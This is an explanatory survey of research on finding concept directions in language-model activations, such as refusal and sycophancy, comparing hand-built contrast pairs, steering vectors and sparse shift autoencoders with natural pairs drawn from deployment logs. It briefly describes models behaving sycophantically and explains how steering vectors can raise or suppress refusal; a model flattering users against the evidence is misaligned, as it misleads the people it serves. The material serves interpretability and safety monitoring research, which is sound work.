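# Using natural variation in deployment data to separate the concepts inside language models

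## What a concept direction is, and what deployment logs record

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. To make each prediction, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every token. Some properties of a text, or of the answer a model is about to give, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, activations shift one way when a model refuses a request and another way when it is sycophantic, meaning it flatters the user or agrees against the evidence. A direction along which one concept changes is called a concept direction. AI safety researchers look for these directions because they can use them to monitor a model's behaviour, and sometimes to alter it, without retraining.

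Researchers usually start the search for a concept direction from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts written or generated to differ in one chosen concept. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the complexity of natural language makes such pairs hard to construct. Users of deployed models produce related texts without meaning to when they edit drafts, ask for another answer, pick one of two responses or correct mistakes. These natural pairs take no extra work to produce, but it is an open question whether they vary enough, and cleanly enough, to replace contrast pairs for concepts that matter to safety. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on real logs, so the evidence comes from theory, experiments on constructed data, and studies of logs that researchers made for other purposes.

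### Activations as sums of concepts

Most of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) writes as z = Ac. Here z is the activation, c is a vector whose entries give the strength of each concept in the text, and A is a fixed matrix whose columns are the concepts' directions. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the same idea as a plain sum of concept vectors.

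In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, suppose the refusal direction is (2, 0) and the apology direction is (1, 2). An apologetic refusal then has the activation (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2), and an answer that apologises but complies has the activation (1, 2). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives (2, 0), the refusal direction, because the apology is in both texts and cancels. A good contrast pair works this way. An answer that neither refuses nor apologises has the activation (0, 0), and subtracting that from the apologetic refusal's activation gives (3, 2), which is neither concept's direction.

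The same example can illustrate two common tools, steering vectors and probes. A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding (2, 0) to (1, 2) turns apologetic compliance into apologetic refusal, while adding (3, 2) to get more refusals would also bring more apologies. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. Half the first coordinate minus a quarter of the second correctly reads refusal, giving 1 for the apologetic refusal and 0 for the apologetic compliance. The probe's weights, (0.5, −0.25), point in a different direction from refusal because the probe also has to subtract apology's contribution to the first coordinate. The best direction for reading a concept is the same as the right one for changing it only when the concept directions are at right angles.

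Concept directions in real models are seldom orthogonal. Activations have thousands of coordinates, but a model has to represent many more features than that. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard explanation, superposition, in which the network represents the extra features as overlapping directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes orthogonality as "rarely perfect" in practice and notes that directions can also drift between layers or languages.

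Whether the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on the case. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version; some transformer models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a particular model, layer, feature and data set. An example in their survey shows why the feature's definition matters. Researchers used probes on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's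 pieces from the opponent's on the same boards.

The survey cites a study of refusal and sycophancy in a 28-layer model, in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th layer. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch. Lee and colleagues also stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

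### Why activations alone do not settle the concepts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for concept directions without pairs or labels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes the common design. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, keeps the few largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each remaining number. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Researchers hope that each learned vector will be the direction of one concept.

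The obstacle is entanglement, where a single coordinate of an activation typically mixes several features (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*), as the first coordinate does in the refusal example. There may be many ways to unmix them, and a method is useful for steering only if it finds the right one. Joshi and colleagues call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale.

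Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. Two training runs on the same activations can yield different features, and Nelson and colleagues prove that even when the learned vectors are fixed, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different features. This instability may matter less in practice than it seems to. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs across random seeds, models and layers, and found that the features that recur carry most of the useful signal. The unstable features matter little individually, and the low-dimensional subspaces they reflect do recur. These results are more reassuring for describing a model than for steering it, which requires a particular direction within the subspace.

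The difficulty is older than this use of SAEs. In the late 2010s many researchers were trying to learn the separate factors behind images, such as an object's shape, size and colour, from unlabelled pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that each new factor depends on all the old ones but the distribution of the factors stays the same. The distribution of the pictures then stays the same too, so a method trained only on pictures cannot tell the true factors from the scrambled ones.

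If the strengths of refusal and apology in the toy model vary independently from text to text, each following the standard bell curve, we can define two new factors: the sum of the strengths divided by √2, and their difference divided by √2. These factors are also independent and follow the same curve. The same activations can then be written as sums along (3, 2) and (1, −2) instead of (2, 0) and (1, 2). Both pairs of "concept directions" fit every activation equally well, but one includes the mixed direction that produced unwanted apologies.

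The example uses a bell curve for simplicity, but the theorem does not depend on it. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and allows any process for turning them into observations. If that process is linear and the independent factors do not follow a bell curve, an older technique called independent component analysis can recover them, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore one of the extra assumptions that the theorem shows are needed, and sparsity is another. SAEs may still succeed, but only if such assumptions are true of language models, which more unlabelled text cannot establish.

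The paper's experiments suggested that the point matters in practice. The team trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and tuning settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

### Pairs as a way out

Within about a year, two groups showed that pairs of observations could supply the missing information. Such pairs are a form of weak supervision, which is training information that is easier to collect but less exact than labels.

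Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed two kinds of pair. In match pairing, both observations share the value of a known factor, as when two photographs show different people wearing the same glasses. In rank pairing, the observations are unrelated, but someone has recorded which has more of a given factor. They also split disentanglement into two properties. A learned coordinate for size is consistent if the object's size never changes while the coordinate stays fixed, and restricted if changing the coordinate changes only size. A coordinate can have either property without the other. The properties also combine across factors, so several partial hints can add up to a full separation. For example, if one group of coordinates is consistent for size and shape together, and an overlapping group is consistent for shape and colour together,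 then the coordinates they share are consistent for shape alone.

Match pairing requires someone to know which factors the two observations share. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Their motivating example was a camera filming a robot arm, where some joints move between two nearby frames and others don't, and nobody has noted which. They proved that knowing how many factors changed is enough to recover all of them, up to their order and a rescaling of each one. The proof assumes unlimited data, independent and continuous factors, and a smooth, invertible process from factors to images. For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that stays the same within both of two randomly drawn pairs. In practice they did not know the number of changes either, so they estimated it for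 each pair, assuming that at least one factor had stayed the same. They trained more than 15,000 models on five image data sets, including one of real robot images, and the method reliably separated the factors.

The toy model illustrates why pairs help. If only refusal changes within some pairs and only apology within others, every difference lies along (2, 0) or (1, 2). The rival directions (3, 2) and (1, −2) can explain these differences only if both factors changed in every pair, so knowing that only one factor changed each time rules them out. If refusal and apology always change together in fixed proportion, every difference lies along (3, 2), and the pairs cannot distinguish the two sets of directions.

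These results come from work on image modelling, and one of their assumptions clearly fails for language models. There are more concepts than coordinates, so an activation cannot determine every concept. Joshi and colleagues observe that subtracting the activations of two texts eases this problem. Subtraction removes whatever the texts share, so only the concepts that vary within pairs need to fit into the available dimensions. Their sparse shift autoencoder uses this to learn from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts.

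### Four kinds of natural pair

A pair's concept shift is the set of concepts that change between its two members, along with the size of each change. Ordinary use of a language model produces four kinds of pair, which differ in how much we can infer about the shift.

| Natural pair | What stays fixed | What may vary | What the user's act indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and edited version | The model's input and every passage the user left alone | Content, tone, length and format, often several at once | The user preferred the new wording; the reason is usually unstated |
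| First and regenerated answer | The conversation up to that point | Anything that random sampling can change | The user wanted another attempt |
| Two responses offered for a choice | The conversation and the moment of asking | Anything in the response, and sometimes the model behind it | Which response the user liked better overall |
| Answer before and after a correction | The user, the task and the earlier turns | What the user objected to, plus any side effects | A fault in the first answer, sometimes in so many words |

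Edits give the most exact record of where two texts differ, but a single revision can combine several changes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' revisions of notes drafted by software. They had to break each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that reflect a single intention. Editors can also add facts that the model never had. The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Public data sets of chats exist, but real clinicians' edits to such notes are not publicly available.

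Regeneration is in principle the cleanest case, because everything before the answer stays the same. If a model sometimes refuses a request, one attempt may be a refusal and the next an answer, which is nearly a ready-made contrast pair for refusal. For most requests, the two attempts will presumably differ in little except wording. It can also be unclear why a user regenerated. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes regenerating answers because of server errors and then having to say whether the new response was better or worse than one that had never appeared. Regenerations can be plentiful, though. Chai Research, the company behind a chat app, reported around 2023 that users retried about 20% of its more than 70 million daily responses, edited 3% and rated 1%.

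Some services show two responses side by side and ask the user to choose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this practice with an earlier version of ChatGPT. It resembles rank pairing, but Shu and colleagues assume that one knows which factor the ranking is about, whereas a user ranks whole responses for any reason, and sometimes for none. In another forum post, *Stupid Feature*, a user complains of having to pick between two bad answers and, another time, between two identical ones.

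Of the events in deployment logs, user corrections give the most direct evidence of which concept should change. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) follows an earlier scheme that sorts negative feedback into four types: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for missing information. Only some of these identify a particular fault. The model also produces its second answer with the first answer and the user's criticism in context, so part of any difference in activations between the two answers will come from processing criticism, whatever the criticism was about.

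### What a log would have to supply

A log can stand in for contrast pairs if it has variation in the concept of interest, some hint about which concept varied, and a way to obtain the activations. In some pairs, the concept must change while the concepts that usually change with it stay the same. Otherwise the directions stay mixed, however many pairs there are. Hints are scarcer than the volume of chat suggests. *WildReward* (2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, about 82% of the users' follow-up messages carried no explicit feedback and 17% carried negative feedback. Some of the negative feedback was unjustified, such as complaints about a model rightly refusing a sensitive request. Such a complaint can still be useful for studying refusal, because it shows that a refusal took place, but it would mislead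 anyone who treated it as a sign of a faulty answer.

Public chat logs don't include activations. A logged conversation is an alternating series of user and model messages, which is how Liu and colleagues treat it. Anyone who wants activations has to run the text through a model again, which is routine. Joshi and colleagues, for example, ran their text pairs through two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, and took the vector at the final token. If the log's owner still has the same model and the full input, including any hidden instructions, running the model over its own answer should closely reproduce the original activations. Outsiders usually have neither the model nor the full input. OpenAI has not released the weights of the GPT models in WildChat, so an outside researcher can only measure how some other model represents their words.

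Edits raise a further problem, because the model never wrote the edited text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models process their own writing differently from other text. Five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model was most certain about the next token when reading its own answers. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. When the researchers kept the model and chat format fixed but replaced its turns with another model's, the internal patterns that track surprise and uncertainty lay in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one for its own turns. Similarly, in an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted the out-of-place word "bread" in a model's response, and the model then called it an accident.

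Neither study examined human edits, or the directions for refusal and sycophancy, so the consequence for natural pairs is an inference. In an edit pair, the model wrote the original, but someone else wrote part of the edited version. Averaging over many edits would cancel unrelated changes but reinforce this difference in authorship along with the concept. Pairs of regenerated answers, or of responses offered as a choice, avoid the problem if the same model wrote both. With edits, a researcher could present both versions to the model as someone else's text. That would reduce the difference, but the resulting direction would describe how the model represents a refusal it reads, which may differ from its state when it refuses.

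## Hand-built contrast pairs: what they show and where they mislead

Contrastive activation addition is the usual way to get a concept direction from contrast pairs, and natural pairs would have to replace or supplement it. Researchers have studied its failures closely, and these show which properties of the pairs matter.

### The standard recipe

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct or change the model. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A accepts the change and answer B declines it. The recipe has four steps:

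1. Append the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, run the text through the model, and record the activation at that letter in one chosen layer.
2. Do the same with the letter of the opposite answer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first.
4. Average the differences over all the questions.

In symbols, for n questions,

v = (1/n) Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)],

where pᵢ is a question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the letters of the two answers, and a is the activation at the letter. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of v to the activation at every token after the user's prompt.

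Panickssery and colleagues tested the vectors at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the vectors worked best around layer 13. They generally shifted the models' answers to new multiple-choice questions, although in one test adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the larger model's sycophancy score. They also shifted free-form answers, according to ratings by GPT-4.

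The two texts in a pair differ by one letter, so subtracting their activations removes nearly everything about the question but leaves the effect of the letter. The activations always clustered by letter, A or B, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The letter's effect therefore has to cancel across pairs, which happens if the behaviour is answer A about as often as answer B. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, assigned the letters at random to achieve this.

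*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two variants. An earlier method used a single pair, and another replaces the average with the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Language models now often write the pairs. For *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. The researchers excluded the xylophone concept because its vector did not make the model talk about xylophones. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a fixed template that yields pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

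### What averaging removes

If activations are sums of concept directions, the average difference in activations across the pairs is the sum of those directions, each weighted by its concept's average change. Opposite changes cancel, so the average keeps only the concepts that change in one direction on balance.

In the toy model, where refusal lies along (2, 0) and apology along (1, 2), suppose that every pair adds one unit of refusal. If apology rises by one unit in half the pairs and falls by one unit in the rest, the average difference is (2, 0), although no single pair differs by exactly that. If apology rises in three quarters of the pairs and falls in one quarter, it rises by half a unit on average, and v is (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (2.5, 1). More pairs would give a more precise estimate of (2.5, 1), which is still the wrong direction for refusal.

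The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that v therefore doesn't depend on which positive text is paired with which negative one. Pairing still helps because it puts the same questions on both sides.

Hand-built sets are often unbalanced. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the positive and negative texts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where a direction for age also changes gender if most of the old people in the data are men.

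In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) skewed the topics in their data on purpose to measure the damage. They sorted instructions for ten concepts into five topics, then built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The vector's steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. Removing the topic's direction raised it to 0.583, but that required topic labels. Their own method, which needs labels only for the concepts, reached 0.543 by keeping the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples do.

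These vectors came from comparing one concept's average with the average over all concepts, not from matched pairs. If each text had been paired with another on the same topic, subtraction would have removed the topic but left any difference in length or tone. Such differences are the more likely problem when the pair is two answers to the same request.

### Does successful steering identify a direction?

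Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) raise a more radical objection in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that infinitely many vectors steer a model equally well, so nobody can tell which one represents the concept.

Their proof uses a linear approximation. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, or logit. Adding αv to an activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond to small changes. If u is in the null space of J, meaning Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect on the output and behavioural testing cannot distinguish them.

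The experiments used 50 pairs of prompts per trait to build a vector v for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each model was steered with v alone and with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, and classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. Cohen's d measured the gap between the two average scores in units of their typical spread, with values under 0.2 counted as negligible. Over ten random vectors, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. The experiments also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27.

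The proof limits what can be learned from outputs, but contrast pairs use activations. The toy model's refusal probe gives 1 for both (2, 0) and (3, 2), so a researcher who checked only whether the outputs were refusals could not tell them apart. Pairs in which apology stays fixed give (2, 0), not (3, 2). Venkatesh and Kurapath assume access to the activations at one layer, but their formal definition of equivalence compares only what the later layers produce. Their theorem therefore does not rule out identifying a direction from activation differences, though whether this works depends on what else changes within the pairs.

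The size of the null space is also unclear. These models have more possible tokens than activation coordinates, so J need not have one. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate its size from activations on 200 prompts, which varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The dimensions along which activations vary may differ from those the later layers respond to, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown the two to match. If each prompt supplied one activation, the sample could not have varied along more than 200 dimensions.

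The test with random vectors is also weak evidence. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so adding a random vector leaves v intact and contributes almost nothing along any other direction that affects the trait. The test would give a small d even if v were the trait's only true direction. The added vectors also had length 1, and the paper does not state whether v did, so they may have been short compared with v.

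An appendix reports a test with vectors as long as v. Adding one of them changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v did, so these vectors were not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more, but a replacement also moves the activation √2 times as far as an addition. If v and random vectors affected the logits about equally, that alone would make the ratio of the smaller change to the larger about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the extra changes are incoherent and so do not affect the trait. That may well be true, but the two vectors still produce different outputs, so they are not equivalent in the sense of the proof.

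The comparison with principal components has a simpler problem, which is that a component's sign is arbitrary. If u is a principal component, so is −u. Researchers can choose the sign that agrees with the average difference, as Xenos and colleagues did for one of the methods they tested, but Venkatesh and Kurapath give no rule for choosing it. They single out sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54. Flipping the component makes it +0.54, the closest match of all ten. If they steered with the unflipped component and it did represent sentiment, it should have pushed sentiment in the opposite direction from the average difference, so a small d would suggest that neither vector moved the scores much. With every sign aligned, the cosines range from 0.08 to 0.54.

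Two vectors can also share a concept when their cosine is low. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet adding either one raises the first coordinate by one. The objection is still useful as a warning that a vector can steer well without being the concept's direction.

### Signs that a vector will work

Many vectors do not steer well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in the smaller Llama 2 chat model, using 250 pairs for each, and tested each vector on 500 questions. The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

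Vectors were more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along v. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, individual differences were broadly similar in length across behaviours, but they cancelled to very different degrees when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with v would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

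Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same pattern in six models and 38 data sets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76. In artificial activations with a known target direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction.

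This may be a way to check natural pairs without knowing the true direction, but the artificial data left out the hardest case, where an unwanted feature changes along with the intended one. The unwanted features had the same distribution in both sets, so they could add noise to v but not bias it. If apology rose with refusal in every pair, the differences would agree perfectly and the two sets would separate cleanly, but v would still be (3, 2). High agreement therefore shows that v is precise but doesn't establish that it is the intended concept. The evidence from real models is also correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

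### When the vector captures the answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a vector that was effective but wrong. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first entailed or contradicted the second. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model almost always answered "entailment" and never correctly identified a contradiction.

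To fix this, they subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes. Nearly all the successes were entailment problems and nearly all the failures were contradictions, so a contrast meant to capture correct reasoning also captured the difference between the two labels (the label-outcome confound).

When Yuan and Vlachos used the vector only on contradiction problems, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. But when they used it on 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false contradictions. Adding the vector only at the final label had the full effect, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning had none. Accuracy on entailment still fell to 44.2% when they replaced the average with a principal component. Accuracy also fell on more natural text, from at least 95% to 35.4% on a subset of MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs.

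Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength repairs contradictions without harming entailment, but their figures show 100% accuracy on the original data at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, with accuracy collapsing only at 1.5, the strength they used for the main tests. The vector may do less harm at lower strengths, but the confound in its construction remains.

The same thing could easily happen with deployment logs. If most of the answers users regenerate are refusals, the average difference between accepted and rejected answers will contain the refusal direction, even if the researcher wanted a direction for accuracy. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels among successes and failures, or removing the label's direction from the vector. With logs, balancing would mean comparing accepted and rejected answers separately for refusals and for other answers, which works only if the log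 contains enough of each.

### What natural pairs would add and lose

Natural pairs could most obviously improve on the designer's template. Braun and colleagues presented the same questions in seven formats, with or without instructions, worked examples and an appended answer. The resulting vectors for a behaviour steered about equally well, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of the variation arose because they recorded the activation at the answer in some formats and just before it in others, but even among the formats with an appended answer, cosines were as low as 0.25. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already found that for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt were enough to make a vector fail.

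Hand-built pairs are also not always well controlled. One of the formality pairs that Venkatesh and Kurapath used contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with an instruction to text a friend about the quarter, so the medium and audience change along with the formality. Logs would supply many topics, users and styles, so such quirks might cancel out across pairs. They would also show behaviours in full answers to real requests, so a refusal would appear as written text rather than as the answer letter B.

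Contrasting two full responses closely matches the setting in which researchers will use the vector, but it gives them less control over what else changes, so the difference may also reflect the responses' length and wording. *AmbiSteer* (2026) discusses this trade-off for models that respond to ambiguous questions about images.

If these extra changes are random, averaging over more pairs can reduce their effect. If a single pair's difference typically has cosine c with the average over unlimited pairs, and the extra changes are independent across pairs, then averaging roughly (1/c² − 1)/0.108 pairs gives a cosine of 0.95 with that unlimited average. For c = 0.25 this is about 140 pairs, in line with *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where 150 were enough for most behaviours. For c = 0.05 it is about 3,700, which a popular service could easily collect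 for common behaviours but perhaps not for rare ones.

Systematic side effects are harder to remove. A user who deletes flattery from a draft probably also shortens it, and averaging a million such edits would give a direction that combines less flattery with shorter text. A researcher could select pairs so that length rises as often as it falls, but this works only for side effects that someone has thought to measure. For the rest, averaging is unsuitable because it discards the variation between pairs that might reveal which concepts changed separately.

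## Sparse shift autoencoders: learning from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Joshi and colleagues designed the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) to use the variation between pairs that averaging discards. The method approximates each pair's difference in activations as a sum of a few concept changes, using one list of directions for all the pairs. It doesn't need labels showing which concepts changed in which pair. If the method's assumptions hold, each direction on the list corresponds to a single concept and can serve as its steering vector. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and a revised version followed in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

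### How the method works

An SSAE consists of two functions. The encoder r turns a difference δ into a list of numbers that estimates the pair's concept shift, and the decoder q turns the list back into a difference. Training looks for the functions that

minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where E is the average over pairs and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries of a list that are not zero. The quantity to minimise is the reconstruction error, and β caps the average number of concepts that may change in a pair. Each function is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The decoder's matrix has one column per concept, and these columns are the steering vectors.

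Suppose three pairs in the toy model have the differences (2, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 2). The true directions for refusal and apology, (2, 0) and (1, 2), represent these differences with one, one and two changes, or four in all. The alternative directions (3, 2) and (1, −2) also reproduce the differences perfectly, but with two, two and one changes, or five in all. A cap of four changes per three pairs therefore rules out the alternative.

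An SSAE differs from an ordinary SAE in its list as well as its input. The entries can be negative, because a concept can weaken or strengthen between two texts. The list is also much shorter, with one entry for each concept that varies within pairs.

Counting non-zero entries does not suit gradient-based training, so Joshi and colleagues cap the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. This cap alone would be easy to get around, because halving every entry and doubling every column halves the sum without changing the reconstruction. They therefore rescale each column to length 1 after every training step. The theorem behind the method covers the count of non-zero entries but not this substitute.

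The constants could also cause a problem when the pairs come from logs. If every pair runs from a draft to its edited version, and edits usually shorten the text, the decoder's constant can represent the average change without using any of the cap. The columns would then describe only departures from that average. Swapping the order of a random half of the pairs should prevent this by making the average change about zero.

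Training doesn't label the vectors it produces, and their scale and sign are arbitrary. Joshi and colleagues suggest identifying the concept a vector affects by adding different multiples of the vector to an activation and reading the generated text. A few logged pairs that differ for an obvious reason, such as a refusal that became an answer on the second attempt, might be enough to find the refusal vector.

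### What the pairs have to satisfy

The guarantee rests on four assumptions. They refer to V, the set of concepts that change in at least one pair.

1. **Linearity.** The linear representation hypothesis, z = Ac, holds.
2. **Independent directions.** No direction of a concept in V is a combination of the other directions in V.
3. **Full span.** The concept shifts in the data, taken together, span every dimension of V. If refusal and length only ever changed by equal amounts, for example, the shifts would miss a dimension.
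4. **Diversity.** For every concept k in V, the sets of changing concepts that leave out k must together contain all the other concepts in V. In addition, when several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes must vary continuously, with no exact relation between them.

In symbols, if S stands for a set of concepts that change together in some pair, the part of the diversity condition about sets is

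⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k} for every k in V.

Put another way, for any two concepts, some pairs must change one but not the other, and some pairs must do the reverse.

Suppose V contains refusal, length and formality. In one log, some pairs change both refusal and length, and the rest change only formality, so the sets are {refusal, length} and {formality}. The condition fails because the only set without refusal is {formality}, which does not contain length. Refusal and length never change separately in this log.

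In another log, the sets are {refusal, length}, {length, formality} and {refusal, formality}. The only set without refusal is {length, formality}, which contains both of the other concepts. The same check works for length and for formality, so the condition holds even though every pair changes two concepts and the log contains no clean contrast pairs.

Real logs may well fail on one side only. Refusals tend to be shorter than full answers, so a pair in which refusal changes will usually change in length too, while length often changes alone. If this were always so, the sets would be {refusal, length} and {length}. Let a_R and a_L be the two directions, and suppose refusal changes by r and length by l. For any number t, the difference can be written in two ways:

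r·a_R + l·a_L = r·(a_R + t·a_L) + (l − tr)·a_L.

Both versions need two changes for pairs that differ in length and refusal, and one for pairs that differ only in length. The method would recover the length direction, but its direction for refusal, the concept that matters for safety, could have any amount of length mixed in.

### Why mixed directions need more changes

In the log where every pair changes two of the three concepts, suppose each combination of two is equally common. With the true directions, every pair needs two nonzero entries. Rotating the basis can replace refusal and length with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Pairs that change refusal and length still need two nonzero entries. Pairs that change formality and either refusal or length need three, because changing refusal or length alone alters both the sum and the difference. The average rises from 2 to 8/3,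 which exceeds a cap of 2.

In the log with {refusal, length} and {formality}, the {refusal, length} pairs still need two entries after the same rotation, and the {formality} pairs still need one. We therefore can't use sparsity to identify the true directions.

The general proof has two stages. Joshi and colleagues first show that if β equals the true average number of changes, the true directions rebuild every difference exactly and stay within the cap. Any optimal solution must therefore have zero error. Linearity, independent directions and full span then imply that the learned decoder equals A_V·L, where A_V contains the true directions of the concepts in V and L is some invertible matrix. This is not enough for steering, because each learned column could still mix every concept in V.

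The cap prevents entries in the learned list from mixing concepts. Each entry is a weighted sum of the true concept changes, and because L is invertible, each entry can be matched to a different concept to which it gives some weight. When that concept changes, the entry is almost certain to be non-zero, because the sizes of the changes vary continuously and have zero probability of cancelling exactly. Every entry is therefore active at least as often as its concept changes, and the cap rules out any additional activity. If refusal's entry also gave weight to length, it would be active in pairs where length changes and refusal does not. The diversity condition guarantees such pairs for every other concept, so refusal's entry can give weight only to refusal. The argument comes from *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2023), by Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues.

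Without the requirement about sizes, sparsity can favour the wrong concepts. Suppose 90% of pairs change refusal and length by exactly equal amounts, 5% change length and formality, and 5% change refusal and formality. The mixed concept "refusal minus length" then doesn't change in 90% of the pairs, so a basis that includes it needs only 1.2 changes per pair on average, while the true basis needs 2. Concepts that are either on or off can produce exact relations of this kind when several switch together. The strength of a refusal in a model's activations probably varies more than its presence in the text does, which would help, but this needs checking.

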